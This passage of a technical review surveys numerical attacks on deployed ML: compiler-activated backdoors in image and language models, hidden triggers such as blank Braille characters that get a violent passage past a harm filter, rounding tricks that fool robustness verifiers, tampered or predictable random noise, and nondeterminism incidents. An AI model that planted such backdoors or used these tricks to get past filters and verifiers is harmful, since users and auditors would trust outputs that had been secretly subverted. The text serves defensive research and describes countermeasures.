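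The strongest evidence for the paper's interpretation is that the effect persists when many pixels change, since most such changes should break an exact tie between two logits. A pattern that changes the label in 80% of trials is also more useful to an attacker than a single borderline image. But the attacker would still have to control about half the picture, which is usually enough to create an ordinary adversarial example.

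A later experiment in the paper suggests instead that the triggers come from the decision boundary. The researchers gave three small classifiers extra training and searched again, starting from 1,000 inputs for each, and still found 88, 98 and 126 natural triggers. Extra training might have removed the triggers if they had been hidden content in the weights, but it only moves the decision boundary, which every classifier has. On this view, the figure of 31 models reflects how well the search worked, and a better search might find sensitive inputs for most of the other 69.

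The finding still matters because it shows that compilation can change the labels widely used models give to inputs that someone has searched for, and that a random test of 100 pictures would almost certainly miss such inputs.

### A compiler that is itself malicious

An attacker who controls the compiler can insert a backdoor without relying on rounding differences. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues modified TVM so that it added a backdoor to the models it compiled. The idea goes back to Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert code that appears nowhere in the program's source.

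ImpNet adds a small detector to the compiled model, which checks the input for a pattern of repetition. In text, for example, the pattern might require the word "and" at certain positions and other words at the positions in between. When the detector finds the pattern, the model returns the attacker's answer. Otherwise its output is unchanged. The attack succeeded every time and had no effect on clean inputs.

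An attacker can write a natural-sounding passage with "and" in the right places, or add blank Braille characters, which look just like spaces in many typefaces, to an existing text. In one demonstration, a filter flagged a violent passage as harmful but accepted the same text once it contained those characters.

The trigger pattern is very unlikely to occur by accident. The text version has 22 bits of entropy, or about 4.2 million equally likely patterns, and the chosen one doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The image version has 300 bits. Clifford and colleagues argue that even a defender who knew the style of trigger couldn't search for it. That is clearly true of the image version, but a determined defender with a small model may be able to try all 4.2 million text patterns.

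They describe three ways to get such a compiler into use. The attacker could publish an already compiled model, distribute a compiler as a ready-made program, or contribute a new component to an existing compiler project. Whether the last one works depends on how carefully the project reviews new code. As evidence that the risk is real, they cite an attacker who had recently slipped a malicious dependency into PyTorch.

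| | DcL-BD | ImpNet |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | The model's weights | The compiler, or the compiled file |
| Models at risk | The one the attacker published | Potentially any model that passes through the compiler |
| Where a defender could look | The weights and the compiled model | The compiler's source code and the compiled model |
| Extra training before compilation | Weakens the backdoor | Has no effect |
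| Switching to another official compiler | May or may not remove it | Removes it |

DcL-BD is easier to attempt than ImpNet, because anyone can upload a model, while few people can change the code of a popular compiler. ImpNet is more powerful if it succeeds. It doesn't depend on a tiny numerical difference, so a new GPU or a small change in rounding wouldn't disable it.

Clifford and colleagues also cite earlier, related backdoors that exploit quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. These backdoors stay dormant at full precision and become active once someone quantises the model.

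### Compiled language models

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (May 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues extended the attack to language models that generate text. As in DcL-BD, the attacker controls only the published weights, or a small add-on file called a LoRA adapter. The model gives the harmful answer only when the prompt contains a trigger and the model is run in an optimised way.

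They first built a simpler version for one chosen prompt. Like the hardware-triggered backdoor, it relies on a near-tie between two answers. It didn't work on other prompts. Training the model directly to react to the optimisation was also unreliable, because the numerical differences are small and noisy and vary with the input.

In the general version, the attacker finds the place in the network where the optimised and unoptimised models differ most consistently. Many language models contain gates, which use an activation function to let some signals through and suppress others. The attacker changes some of the weights that feed one of these gates, so that the difference pushes the gate's input above or below zero. For Llama-3.2-1B, this meant changing 2.44% of the weights in one part of one layer. The attacker then trains the later layers to produce the harmful answer in response to the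 amplified difference.

The tests covered seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each task offered two answers. In one task, the user asked for help freeing up disk space, and the model had to choose between a clean-up tool and a tool that formats the whole drive. The other tasks involved film reviews, the safety of medical treatments and the safety of physical actions.

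The researchers tried PyTorch's Inductor compiler, CUDA Graphs (which records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it with less overhead), and quantisation to 8-bit integers. The average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4%, depending on the optimisation, and some individual tests reached 100%.

The lower figure is weaker than it looks because, with only two possible answers, a model guessing at random would give the attacker's answer half the time. In an earlier version of the paper, the attacker's answer appeared on average in about 61% of triggered prompts with CUDA Graphs switched on, but the model already answered about 42% of them incorrectly with it switched off. A backdoor like that would be fairly easy to notice when testing the original model. The attack worked much better with Inductor, with success rates of 70% to 100% after compilation and correct answers in 74% to 100%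 of cases before it.

The attack's success also depended on the victim using the software the attacker expected. In the earlier version, a Llama-3.2-1B model prepared for Inductor gave the attacker's answer 99.7% of the time under Inductor but only 34.4% of the time under CUDA Graphs. In the newer version, transfer from Inductor to the vLLM serving program varied markedly.

Wang and colleagues also report that compilation can sometimes turn a refusal into a harmful reply. Their published example is not very convincing, because compilation changed the reply's opening words more than its substance. The uncompiled model first apologises and refuses to help with a hacking request, but then starts to give a plan anyway.

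### Testing the model that will actually run

The most direct defence is to test the compiled model, either instead of the original or as well, because the backdoor is active there and a detector could find it. An ordinary accuracy test won't be enough, because the compiled models in Chen and colleagues' experiments gave the same labels as the originals for at least 99.91% of clean pictures, so the tester has to look for an unknown trigger.

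Some detectors would be hard to use on a compiled model. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger by optimising an input, which normally requires gradients, and many compiled models come as stripped-down files that can't provide them. PyTorch's compiler is an exception because it can still compute gradients through compiled code. STRIP only needs to change the input and observe the outputs, so it should run on any compiled model. Neither study seems to have tested how well these detectors work after compilation, which would be a useful experiment.

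The test also has to match the final set-up closely. The ConvNet that responded only to torch.compile on a GPU would have passed a test with any of the other five combinations. An operator who changes the compiler, the GPU or the number format should therefore repeat the test. This is harder with torch.compile than with a compiler that produces a finished file, because torch.compile compiles the model while the program is running.

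A service could instead run both versions on live inputs and look for disagreements. This should work well against DcL-BD, because a successful attack requires the two versions to give different labels. Clean pictures would cause few false alarms, at most about 9 in 10,000 in these experiments. The same check would catch ImpNet, as long as the reference copy had never passed through the malicious compiler. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar check for language models, with the tested configuration as the reference.

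The drawback is that the operator has to keep running the slower model that compilation was supposed to replace. Checking only a sample of inputs takes less compute but could easily miss an attacker who uses the trigger once. Some phones and other small devices can't run the original model at all. For long generated text, harmless rounding differences would also cause many more false alarms.

Extra training weakens the backdoor, but the results are mixed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 24.43% for the ConvNet and 18.39% for VGG16, where chance is about 10%. For ResNet18, the rate fell from 99.99% to 4.78%, where chance is about 1%. On language models, the best of Wang and colleagues' three defences reduced the success rate to 2% or less. An attacker who expected extra training might be able to design a backdoor that survives it.

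Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, is not ready for this problem. Chen and colleagues mention a tool that checks some of the transformations in MLIR, but it looks for logic errors, not rounding differences. A proof that compilation changes each layer's output by less than a millionth wouldn't rule out DcL-BD either, because the attack is designed to work with differences of about that size. The proof would also have to follow the difference through every later layer to the final label.

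ImpNet requires a different kind of check because the original model is in fact clean. Clifford and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to trace the origin of every part of the process, including the data, the model's architecture, the compiler and the hardware specification. For the compiler, that would mean auditing its source code and confirming that the installed program was built from it, though few people who download a compiler do either.

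## Robustness and privacy guarantees that fail in the software that runs them

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input will alter a model's answer. The proof usually assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but a deployed network rounds after every operation, and the order of those operations depends on its libraries. An attacker can exploit this difference to get a network certified as robust when small changes to an input can still alter its answer.

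The guarantees of randomised smoothing and differential privacy depend on random noise, and can fail when the software produces noise that doesn't match the proof's assumptions.

### What a verifier proves

Suppose a picture of a handwritten 7 has pixel values between 0 and 1, and every pixel can change by up to 0.1. The verifier has to show that the network labels every picture in that range a 7. There are too many pictures to try individually, so it looks for the one where the score for 7 has the smallest lead over the highest rival score. If that lead is positive, no permitted change can alter the label.

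A ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so a network of ReLUs can be written as a set of linear formulas plus a yes-or-no choice for each neuron. MIPVerify, a verifier from 2019, writes the robustness question in this form and sends it to a general optimisation program such as Gurobi. Such verifiers are complete, meaning that in principle they always find either a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers, such as CROWN, calculate a range that should contain each neuron's value. They are faster, but their ranges are often wider than necessary, which leaves some questions undecided.

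A verifier of either type is sound if it never certifies a network that can fail. MIPVerify is not sound because its solver, Gurobi, uses 64-bit floating point, so rounding occurs in both the proof and the network, usually in different places.

### Adversarial images inside a certified range

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT tried to break robustness certificates for networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained two small networks to resist adversarial examples, one on MNIST's handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. The verifier MIPVerify certified the MNIST network on 94.63% of test images for pixel changes of up to 0.1, and the CIFAR-10 network on 44.73% for changes of up to two colour steps.

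Their attack starts from a certified test image:

1. The attacker dims the image until it is only just certified. Ideally, lowering the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 would lose the certificate.
2. The attacker uses the verifier to find the picture within the permitted distance that comes closest to changing the label.
3. The attacker adds random noise of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that picture and keeps any change that reduces the correct label's lead on the target machine. This continues for up to 1,000 rounds, and the picture never leaves the permitted range.

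The third step works because a tiny change to a pixel alters the rounding throughout the network, which shifts the scores by much more than the pixel change alone would.

Jia and Rinard tried the attack on five ways of calculating convolutions in PyTorch, with 32 images from each dataset. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

| Convolution method | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
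| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. It accounts for 32 of the 82 successes, so the value of a certificate depended heavily on the choice of method, which a library can make automatically.

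Many failures occurred because the verifier ran out of time before it found a close enough picture. The attack worked in all 35 cases where the lead on the target machine was below 0.00000083. In 18 of those cases, the picture already had the wrong label before the attacker added any noise.

For an honestly trained network, the practical loss of safety is probably small, because the adversarial image lies at the edge of the permitted range around an image that the attacker has dimmed until it barely qualifies for the certificate. An attacker who could change the pixels slightly more than permitted would expect to find adversarial images anyway. But the certificate is still false as stated, and an attacker who supplies the network can make the error far larger.

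CROWN's wide ranges gave it some protection. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones, whereas MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to defeat CROWN. The network fixes one class's score at 0.0000001 and takes the other's from a neuron whose bias is just enough to keep its output at zero for every permitted input. CROWN proved that this neuron would never switch on, but in all five implementations, rounding could raise its output enough to give the second class the higher score.

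A lead of 0.0000001 looks suspicious, but the attacker can multiply both scores by ten million and limit them to between −2 and 2. The scores then look ordinary, and the rounding error becomes as large as a normal difference between classes.

### A backdoor that the verifier rounds away

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) hid a backdoor from the verifier MIPVerify by using a neuron that adds a huge number, its negative, and 1.

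Near 10^17, for example, neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers are 16 apart, so rounding removes the 1 unless the computer adds it last. The order of addition therefore determines whether the neuron is on or off.

In this attack the verifier gets the wrong answer for a network that runs correctly when deployed. The supplier of the network can ensure that the deployed program adds the 1 last, but the optimisation program rearranges the problem using rules, many of which are trade secrets, and in the experiments it lost the 1. MIPVerify therefore reported that the switch could never turn on. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of settings with three optimisation programs (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and none of the three ever detected the switch.

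A weight of 10^17 would be easy to spot, so they also spread it over many layers as a product of smaller weights. A product of 2^54, or about 1.8 × 10^16, needs an average weight of only about 2.1 over 50 layers. With that product, the disguised switch fooled MIPVerify with all three programs in 92% to 99% of cases, depending on the settings. It fooled MIPVerify in every case with the larger products they tried.

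They then built the switch into an existing MNIST classifier. The trigger was a value above 0.05 in the top left pixel, which is always 0 in the dataset. When triggered, the network added one to its answer, so a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. MIPVerify checked the network for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and reported that 4.38% of the test images were vulnerable, the same as for the clean network. The true figure was 100%, because changing that one pixel by just over 0.05 is within the 0.1 limit and sets off the trigger in any image.

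Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. After the change, the two huge numbers no longer cancel but differ by up to about 10^8 in either direction, so adding or losing a 1 makes no difference. About half the time, this permanently disables the backdoor. Otherwise the backdoor still works but the verifier can detect it, and in the network they tested, the verifier found it for 98.3% of the test images. An authority could certify the altered network instead of the original, so that either outcome is safe.

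The defence is specific to this switch. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition.

### A sound proof about the wrong network

A verifier that made no rounding errors would have detected the switch. It could still certify a dangerous network, because its proof would cover the network computed in exact arithmetic, and the software that runs the network rounds its results.

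Suppose a neuron adds 10^9, 1 and −10^9, and the next neuron switches on a hidden behaviour if the total is 0. A verifier that works in 64-bit arithmetic gets the exact total, 1, and so proves that the hidden behaviour never appears. In 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near 10^9 are 64 apart, so a library that adds from left to right loses the 1, gets 0 and turns the hidden behaviour on. A library that cancels the large numbers first gets 1 and leaves it off.

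The proof in this example is theoretically sound because its conclusion is true of the idealised network. Theoretical soundness doesn't guarantee practical soundness, which requires the conclusion to be true of the network as people run it, with its actual number format, libraries and hardware. The switch would be more flexible than the hardware-triggered backdoors of Möller and colleagues, because it needs neither a near-tie nor an image chosen in advance.

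Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a safety margin, for example by verifying robustness to changes of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999, is not a reliable fix. Nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, because an attacker who designs the network can magnify a rounding error as much as they like.

Widening the bounds at every step to allow for rounding is more reliable. The rounding error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most about (n − 1) × u × S, where S is the total of their absolute values and u is about 6 × 10^−8 for 32-bit numbers. For the invented switch, n is 3 and S is about 2 × 10^9, so the error could be as large as 240. A verifier that allowed for this could establish only that the total lies between about −240 and 240, so it would not certify the network. For an ordinary sum of 1,000 terms with S equal to 10, the allowance is only about 0.0006.

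These allowances build up from layer to layer, and a network loses its certificate on any image where their total exceeds the correct label's lead. They also assume plain addition in a known number format. Jia and Rinard point out that the Winograd method, or a chip with a less precise format, would invalidate the result or require a new analysis. They recommend stating which implementations a sound verifier's results cover.

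Another option is to verify the exact order of operations in the deployed program. This avoids unnecessary allowances, but the certificate may no longer hold if the operator changes the GPU, updates a library or alters the batch size. Checking every possible order individually is infeasible, because even ten numbers can be added in pairs in 34,459,425 ways and a neuron may add thousands.

A verifier can avoid rounding by using an optimisation program that calculates with fractions, but its proofs hold only for a network that also avoids rounding. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supported such networks, and they doubted that exact verification would be fast enough.

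Whole-number arithmetic removes the problem. If every input and weight in a layer is a multiple of 0.01, the exact sum is a multiple of 0.0001. As long as the computer's error stays below 0.00005, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 recovers the exact sum, whatever order the terms are added in. The network and the verifier then compute the same result. CertiSum uses a related idea to get identical results from different GPUs.

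The extreme case is a binarised network, whose weights and activations have only two possible values. Verifiers for such networks can be both sound and complete, but researchers know much less about how to train coarsely quantised networks to be robust. For a small network in a safety-critical product, the restriction may well be worth accepting, because the certificate would still hold if the library changed.

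### Randomised smoothing and altered noise

Complete verification is slow, so Jia and Rinard used only 32 images per dataset, even though their networks had just four layers. Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks because it only requires running them.

The method adds random noise to an image thousands of times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows the bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability at least p, then no change smaller than

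R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian value falls with probability p. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is 0.32. If p rises to 0.99, R grows to 0.58. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Since the program can only estimate p from a sample, it uses a cautious figure, and the certificate typically holds with 99.9% confidence.

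The formula is valid only for Gaussian noise. If the noise only makes pixels brighter, for instance, the test doesn't cover what happens when they get darker, and the winning label may seem more secure than it is.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) produced this kind of error by altering NumPy's default random-number generator, PCG64. The generator outputs 64 random bits at a time. To turn them into a Gaussian value, NumPy uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign and the remaining 55 for the position within the slice. Each of their three attacks tampers with one of these groups of bits and has a setting that controls how often or how strongly it does so.

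They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table covers images that kept the same label under attack.

| Altered bits | Images with R inflated more than 1.5 times | Largest inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, always positive | 28% | 81 times |
| Sign, mildest setting | 9% | 18 times |
| Slice, strongest setting | 26% | 41 times |
| Slice, mildest setting | 7% | 6 times |
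| Position, strongest setting | 4% | 2.1 times |

The 81-fold inflation comes from a single image, and a ratio that large is easiest to get when the true radius is close to zero, so the middle column is more informative. In earlier tests on ImageNet, a search out to 1.5 times the certified radius found an adversarial example 17% of the time, and a search out to twice the radius found one 53% of the time. An attacker could also alter the noise to shrink the certified radius, so that the victim wastes computing time or discards a correct answer.

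### Whether tests catch the altered generator

The randomness tests of NIST, the US standards institute, can detect the attack in long samples but not reliably in short ones, although Dahiya and colleagues report that they fail to detect it. With a million bits, three of NIST's fifteen tests caught every version. The simplest of the three compares the number of ones and zeros. A good generator should pass it in at least 980 of 1,000 runs, but the mildest sign and slice attacks passed in only 299 and 309. The tests mostly missed these attacks in samples of fewer than about 100,000 bits, which is far above NIST's 100-bit minimum for the three tests.

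An operator has plenty of data for a longer test, since one noisy CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 random values, or almost 200,000 bits. Dahiya and colleagues say the full test suite takes hours, which is too long to run it while a model is running, but counting ones and zeros should be quick.

Testing the finished noise can also help detect attacks. With 5,000 values, the Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether values follow the bell curve, caught every sign and slice attack except the mildest slice attack. Dahiya and colleagues recommend using several such tests with around 100,000 values, because each test detected different attacks.

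The attacker has to control the source of the random numbers, and someone who can alter a victim's copy of NumPy could do damage in simpler ways. The attack makes more sense if a cloud company supplies the noise or performs the certification. Dahiya and colleagues also point to a precedent in cryptography, the random-number generator Dual EC. The US National Security Agency pushed it into a standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products, although researchers had already raised doubts about it.

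### Predictable seeds in machine-learning software

Random numbers can also be weak without tampering. A software generator runs a fixed calculation from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who learns the seed can reproduce the whole sequence. A cryptographically secure generator uses an unpredictable seed and produces output that is infeasible to distinguish from true randomness.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) compares the random number generators in 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries. The table shows seven of them.

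| Software | Default seed | Cryptographically secure generator |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | The operating system's random source, with exceptions on Windows | Not built in |
| TensorFlow | The operating system's random source | No |
| JAX | The user must supply it | No |
| NumPy | The operating system's random source | No |
| Opacus (privacy, for PyTorch) | Same as PyTorch | Available, but off by default |
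| TensorFlow Privacy | The system clock, for some of its noise | No |
| Diffprivlib (privacy) | Depends on the generator | Available |

An insecure random number generator with a good seed is probably adequate for most purposes, such as shuffling training data. Differential privacy needs a generator whose output outsiders can't reproduce. It adds random noise to the result of a calculation so that the result looks much the same whether or not any one person's data was included, and anyone who can reproduce the noise can subtract it.

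Prabhu and colleagues describe how a malicious participant could undo the privacy protection in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send in updates instead of their data. TensorFlow Federated takes the seed for its privacy noise from the server's clock and increases it predictably each round. A participant who knew the server's start time to within ten seconds would have about ten million possible seeds to try, one per microsecond, and a computer can search that many offline. The participant could then remove the noise from the shared updates and try to reconstruct other people's data.

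The secure option in Opacus depends on torchcsprng, an add-on that was last updated in 2021 and doesn't work with recent versions of PyTorch without extra effort. Prabhu and colleagues had to build it from source.

### Privacy noise that rounding gives away

Floating-point noise has gaps that can reveal a private value even when the random generator is unpredictable. Ilya Mironov, whom Dahiya and colleagues credit with the discovery, showed in 2012 that textbook methods for producing Laplace noise, a common choice for privacy, don't give the distribution that the proof assumes. Suppose again that a computer keeps three significant digits, and that the true answer to a query is either 0 or 1. If the answer is 0 and the noise is 0.00512, the published result is 0.00512. If the answer is 1, a result near 0.005 requires noise near −0.995, where neighbouring values are 0.001 apart, so the result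 can be 0.005 or 0.006 but never 0.00512. Anyone who sees 0.00512 therefore knows that the true answer was 0. Mironov's repair limits the result to a fixed range and rounds it to a coarse grid, which loses some accuracy. Some later software draws the noise as whole numbers from the start.

Protection against floating-point attacks in Opacus reduces reported privacy violations but doesn't eliminate them. Prabhu and colleagues tested the library's Gaussian noise with Delta-Siege, a program that looks for violations of a privacy guarantee. They used six privacy settings, with and without a secure generator. Delta-Siege reported violations in 119 of 120 runs without the protection and 68 of 120 with it. For two of the settings, it still reported a violation in every run with the protection on.

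Switching to the secure generator hardly changed these counts, so predictable noise and noise with the wrong distribution need separate repairs. An audit of the distribution won't reveal that someone could predict the noise, because an insecure generator can still produce the right distribution.

### What better generators cost

Prabhu and colleagues also built RNGGuard, a program that replaces insecure random functions in PyTorch while a model is training. It raised the time for one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data from 15 to 22 seconds. Training with differential privacy, which is slower even without RNGGuard, took 16.5% longer.

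RNGGuard can also test the random numbers as they are generated, but this slows training much more. With differential privacy, one pass through the data took 55 seconds without RNGGuard and 571 seconds with continuous testing. Running the tests alongside the training cut this to 374 seconds, and testing only every tenth sequence cut it to 108 seconds.

These tests use only 100 values at a time. In one trial they caught an attack that replaced Gaussian starting weights with uniformly distributed ones, which is a large change. They would probably miss the mildest of Dahiya and colleagues' attacks, one of which passed a test on 5,000 values. At RNGGuard's threshold, a generator that has not been tampered with should also fail about one test in a hundred, so an operator would see regular false alarms.

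Replacing the generator therefore takes less effort than testing it and is more reliable, as long as the replacement comes from a trusted source. The operator also has to trust the code that turns random bits into Gaussian values, because an attacker who altered that code could distort the noise even if the bits were perfectly random.

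## Answers that change with the batch, and a compiler fault in Anthropic's service

Faults in the software that runs a model can spoil its answers without any attacker. In August and September 2025, a compiler fault sometimes excluded the most probable next token when Anthropic's language model Claude was generating text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes this fault and two others from the same weeks. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

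### How the likeliest token disappeared

To write a reply, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Before picking, the software discards all but the most likely tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token.

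Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs. The token-selection fault occurred only on TPUs. Claude is too large for one TPU, so Anthropic spreads it over tens of chips or more, and the software has to exchange data between them to sort the probabilities.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. They added a workaround, and identified the cause in a code change dated 11 August 2025. The models calculated token probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. The part of the TPU that does this works natively in 32 bits, so the XLA compiler can save time by running some operations in 32-bit precision. The compiler flag `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this and is on by default.

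A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the most likely token can be lost. Suppose its probability is 0.4011. The bf16 format has no values between about 0.4004 and 0.4023, so it stores 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability in 32-bit precision and gets 0.4011. The next step keeps only tokens whose stored probability is at least 0.4011, so it discards the most likely token.

The compiler was working as intended. Extra precision usually makes a calculation more accurate, and it did harm here only because two steps that had to agree used different precisions.

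### A second fault behind the workaround

On 25 or 26 August (the report gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new token-selection code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers believed they had dealt with the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround. Removing it exposed a fault in a different operation, approximate top-k.

Top-k selects the k largest values from a list. The approximate version is faster because it is allowed to make mistakes among the smallest of those values, which hardly matters for tokens that the model would almost never choose. But a bug in the TPU version of XLA sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token. The workaround had accidentally hidden this bug.

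The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had enabled debugging tools. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

| Model | Evidence that the fault affected it | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | Confirmed | Rolled back the change on 4 September |
| Opus 3 | User reports that matched the fault | Rolled back the change on 12 September |
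| Sonnet 4 | Suspected, but engineers couldn't reproduce it | Rolled back the change as a precaution |

The fault affected only Anthropic's own service, not Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic doesn't say how many replies the fault affected. The report's figure of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour is for the routing fault.

For a lasting fix, Anthropic switched to exact top-k and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. The engineers found that exact top-k was no longer too slow to use, and they accepted a small loss of efficiency. They also worked with the XLA team on repairing the compiler.

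### Why Anthropic's tests missed it

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the problem. The benchmark scores were noisy, and Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so a reply could contain an error and still reach the right answer.

Users had been complaining since early August, but the three faults were hard to diagnose because they overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to the conversations where something had gone wrong. The company has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

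The fault was probably harder to find because it depended on batch size. An evaluation run at other batch sizes could have missed it, and an engineer who repeated a user's prompt might have seen a good reply.

### Other people's traffic at temperature zero

Batch size can change a language model's answer even when the software has no bug. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of this effect. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

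All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City". Both are true, so this difference was harmless. But each new token depends on the ones before it, so a one-word difference can lead to many more.

He rejects the common explanation for this, which is that a GPU's parallel workers add their results to a shared total in the unpredictable order in which they finish. He argues that language models rarely use such routines when they generate text. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave bit-identical results every time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same replies.

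The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is with other people's requests, which a user can't control. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can calculate a complete sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the library splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the rounding.

He demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669. This is an ordinary rounding error for 32-bit arithmetic, because the example uses numbers of up to 1,000 and the absolute values of the products in each sum add up to about two billion. The difference is less than one part in a million of that total.

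In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect the final answers to a standard set of 1,319 school maths problems. They ran two models in the serving program SGLang at three levels of load, with random sampling switched off. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

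The overall scores barely changed, with Qwen's accuracy staying between 93.7% and 94.0% at all three levels, because some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A benchmark score can therefore stay almost the same while individual users get different answers.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, are especially sensitive to rounding differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a small rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the rest of the chain. It also found that replies could change with the number and type of GPUs, as well as with the batch size.

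### Kernels that keep the same order

Batch-invariant kernels avoid these changes by keeping the order of additions fixed. He identified three operations in a language model that need such kernels, because each of them adds up many numbers:

- *Normalisation* rescales the numbers in a layer. The kernel always gives each request's sum to a single core, even if this leaves other cores idle.
- *Matrix multiplication* uses one fixed kernel and block size for every batch. This cost about 20% of the speed of Nvidia's cuBLAS library.
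- *Attention* is the hardest. With a long conversation and few users, the GPU has to split the work to run at a reasonable speed.

The usual method for attention is to choose how many pieces are needed to keep the GPU busy and divide the text equally. A text of 1,000 tokens could be split into four pieces of 250 or two of 500, so the boundaries move when the number of pieces changes. He instead fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256 tokens, the same text gives three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of how busy the server is.

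Horace He's attention kernel also lays out cached and new results in the same way, so the amount of a conversation the server has already processed doesn't affect the output. With all these changes, the 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

### The cost in 2025 and 2026

The first batch-invariant version, which He had not put much effort into making fast, was slow. On one GPU, an ordinary vLLM server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with Qwen3-8B, while He's version took 55 seconds, or 42 with a better attention kernel. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, which was based on the same kernels.

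The slowdown is much greater for larger models spread over several GPUs. Xin and colleagues measured the time per output token on four H100 GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of both SGLang and vLLM were often several times slower than normal. The worst results came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so they overstate the slowdown for a service with spare capacity.

The Detent system relies on the fact that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The order of operations changes mainly because the serving program switches between kernels, or changes their settings, as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that control these choices and fixes them before the service starts. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant, so the ordinary kernels always run the same way. *CoRun* (2026) pads the batch so that its shape is repeatable too.

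| Method | Test | Time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's first version | 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 2.1 times |
| The same with better attention | 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 1.39–1.49 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs | 1.59–6.34 times |
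| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs | 2.83–10.3 times |
| Detent | 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs | 1.01–1.22 times |
| BlockLock | 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, batches of four | 1.05–1.07 times |

The tests used different workloads and measured time in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. The figures for Detent and BlockLock come from their developers. Detent needs tuning for the expected traffic. In one test, it took more than four times as long with settings meant for another kind of traffic as with the right settings.

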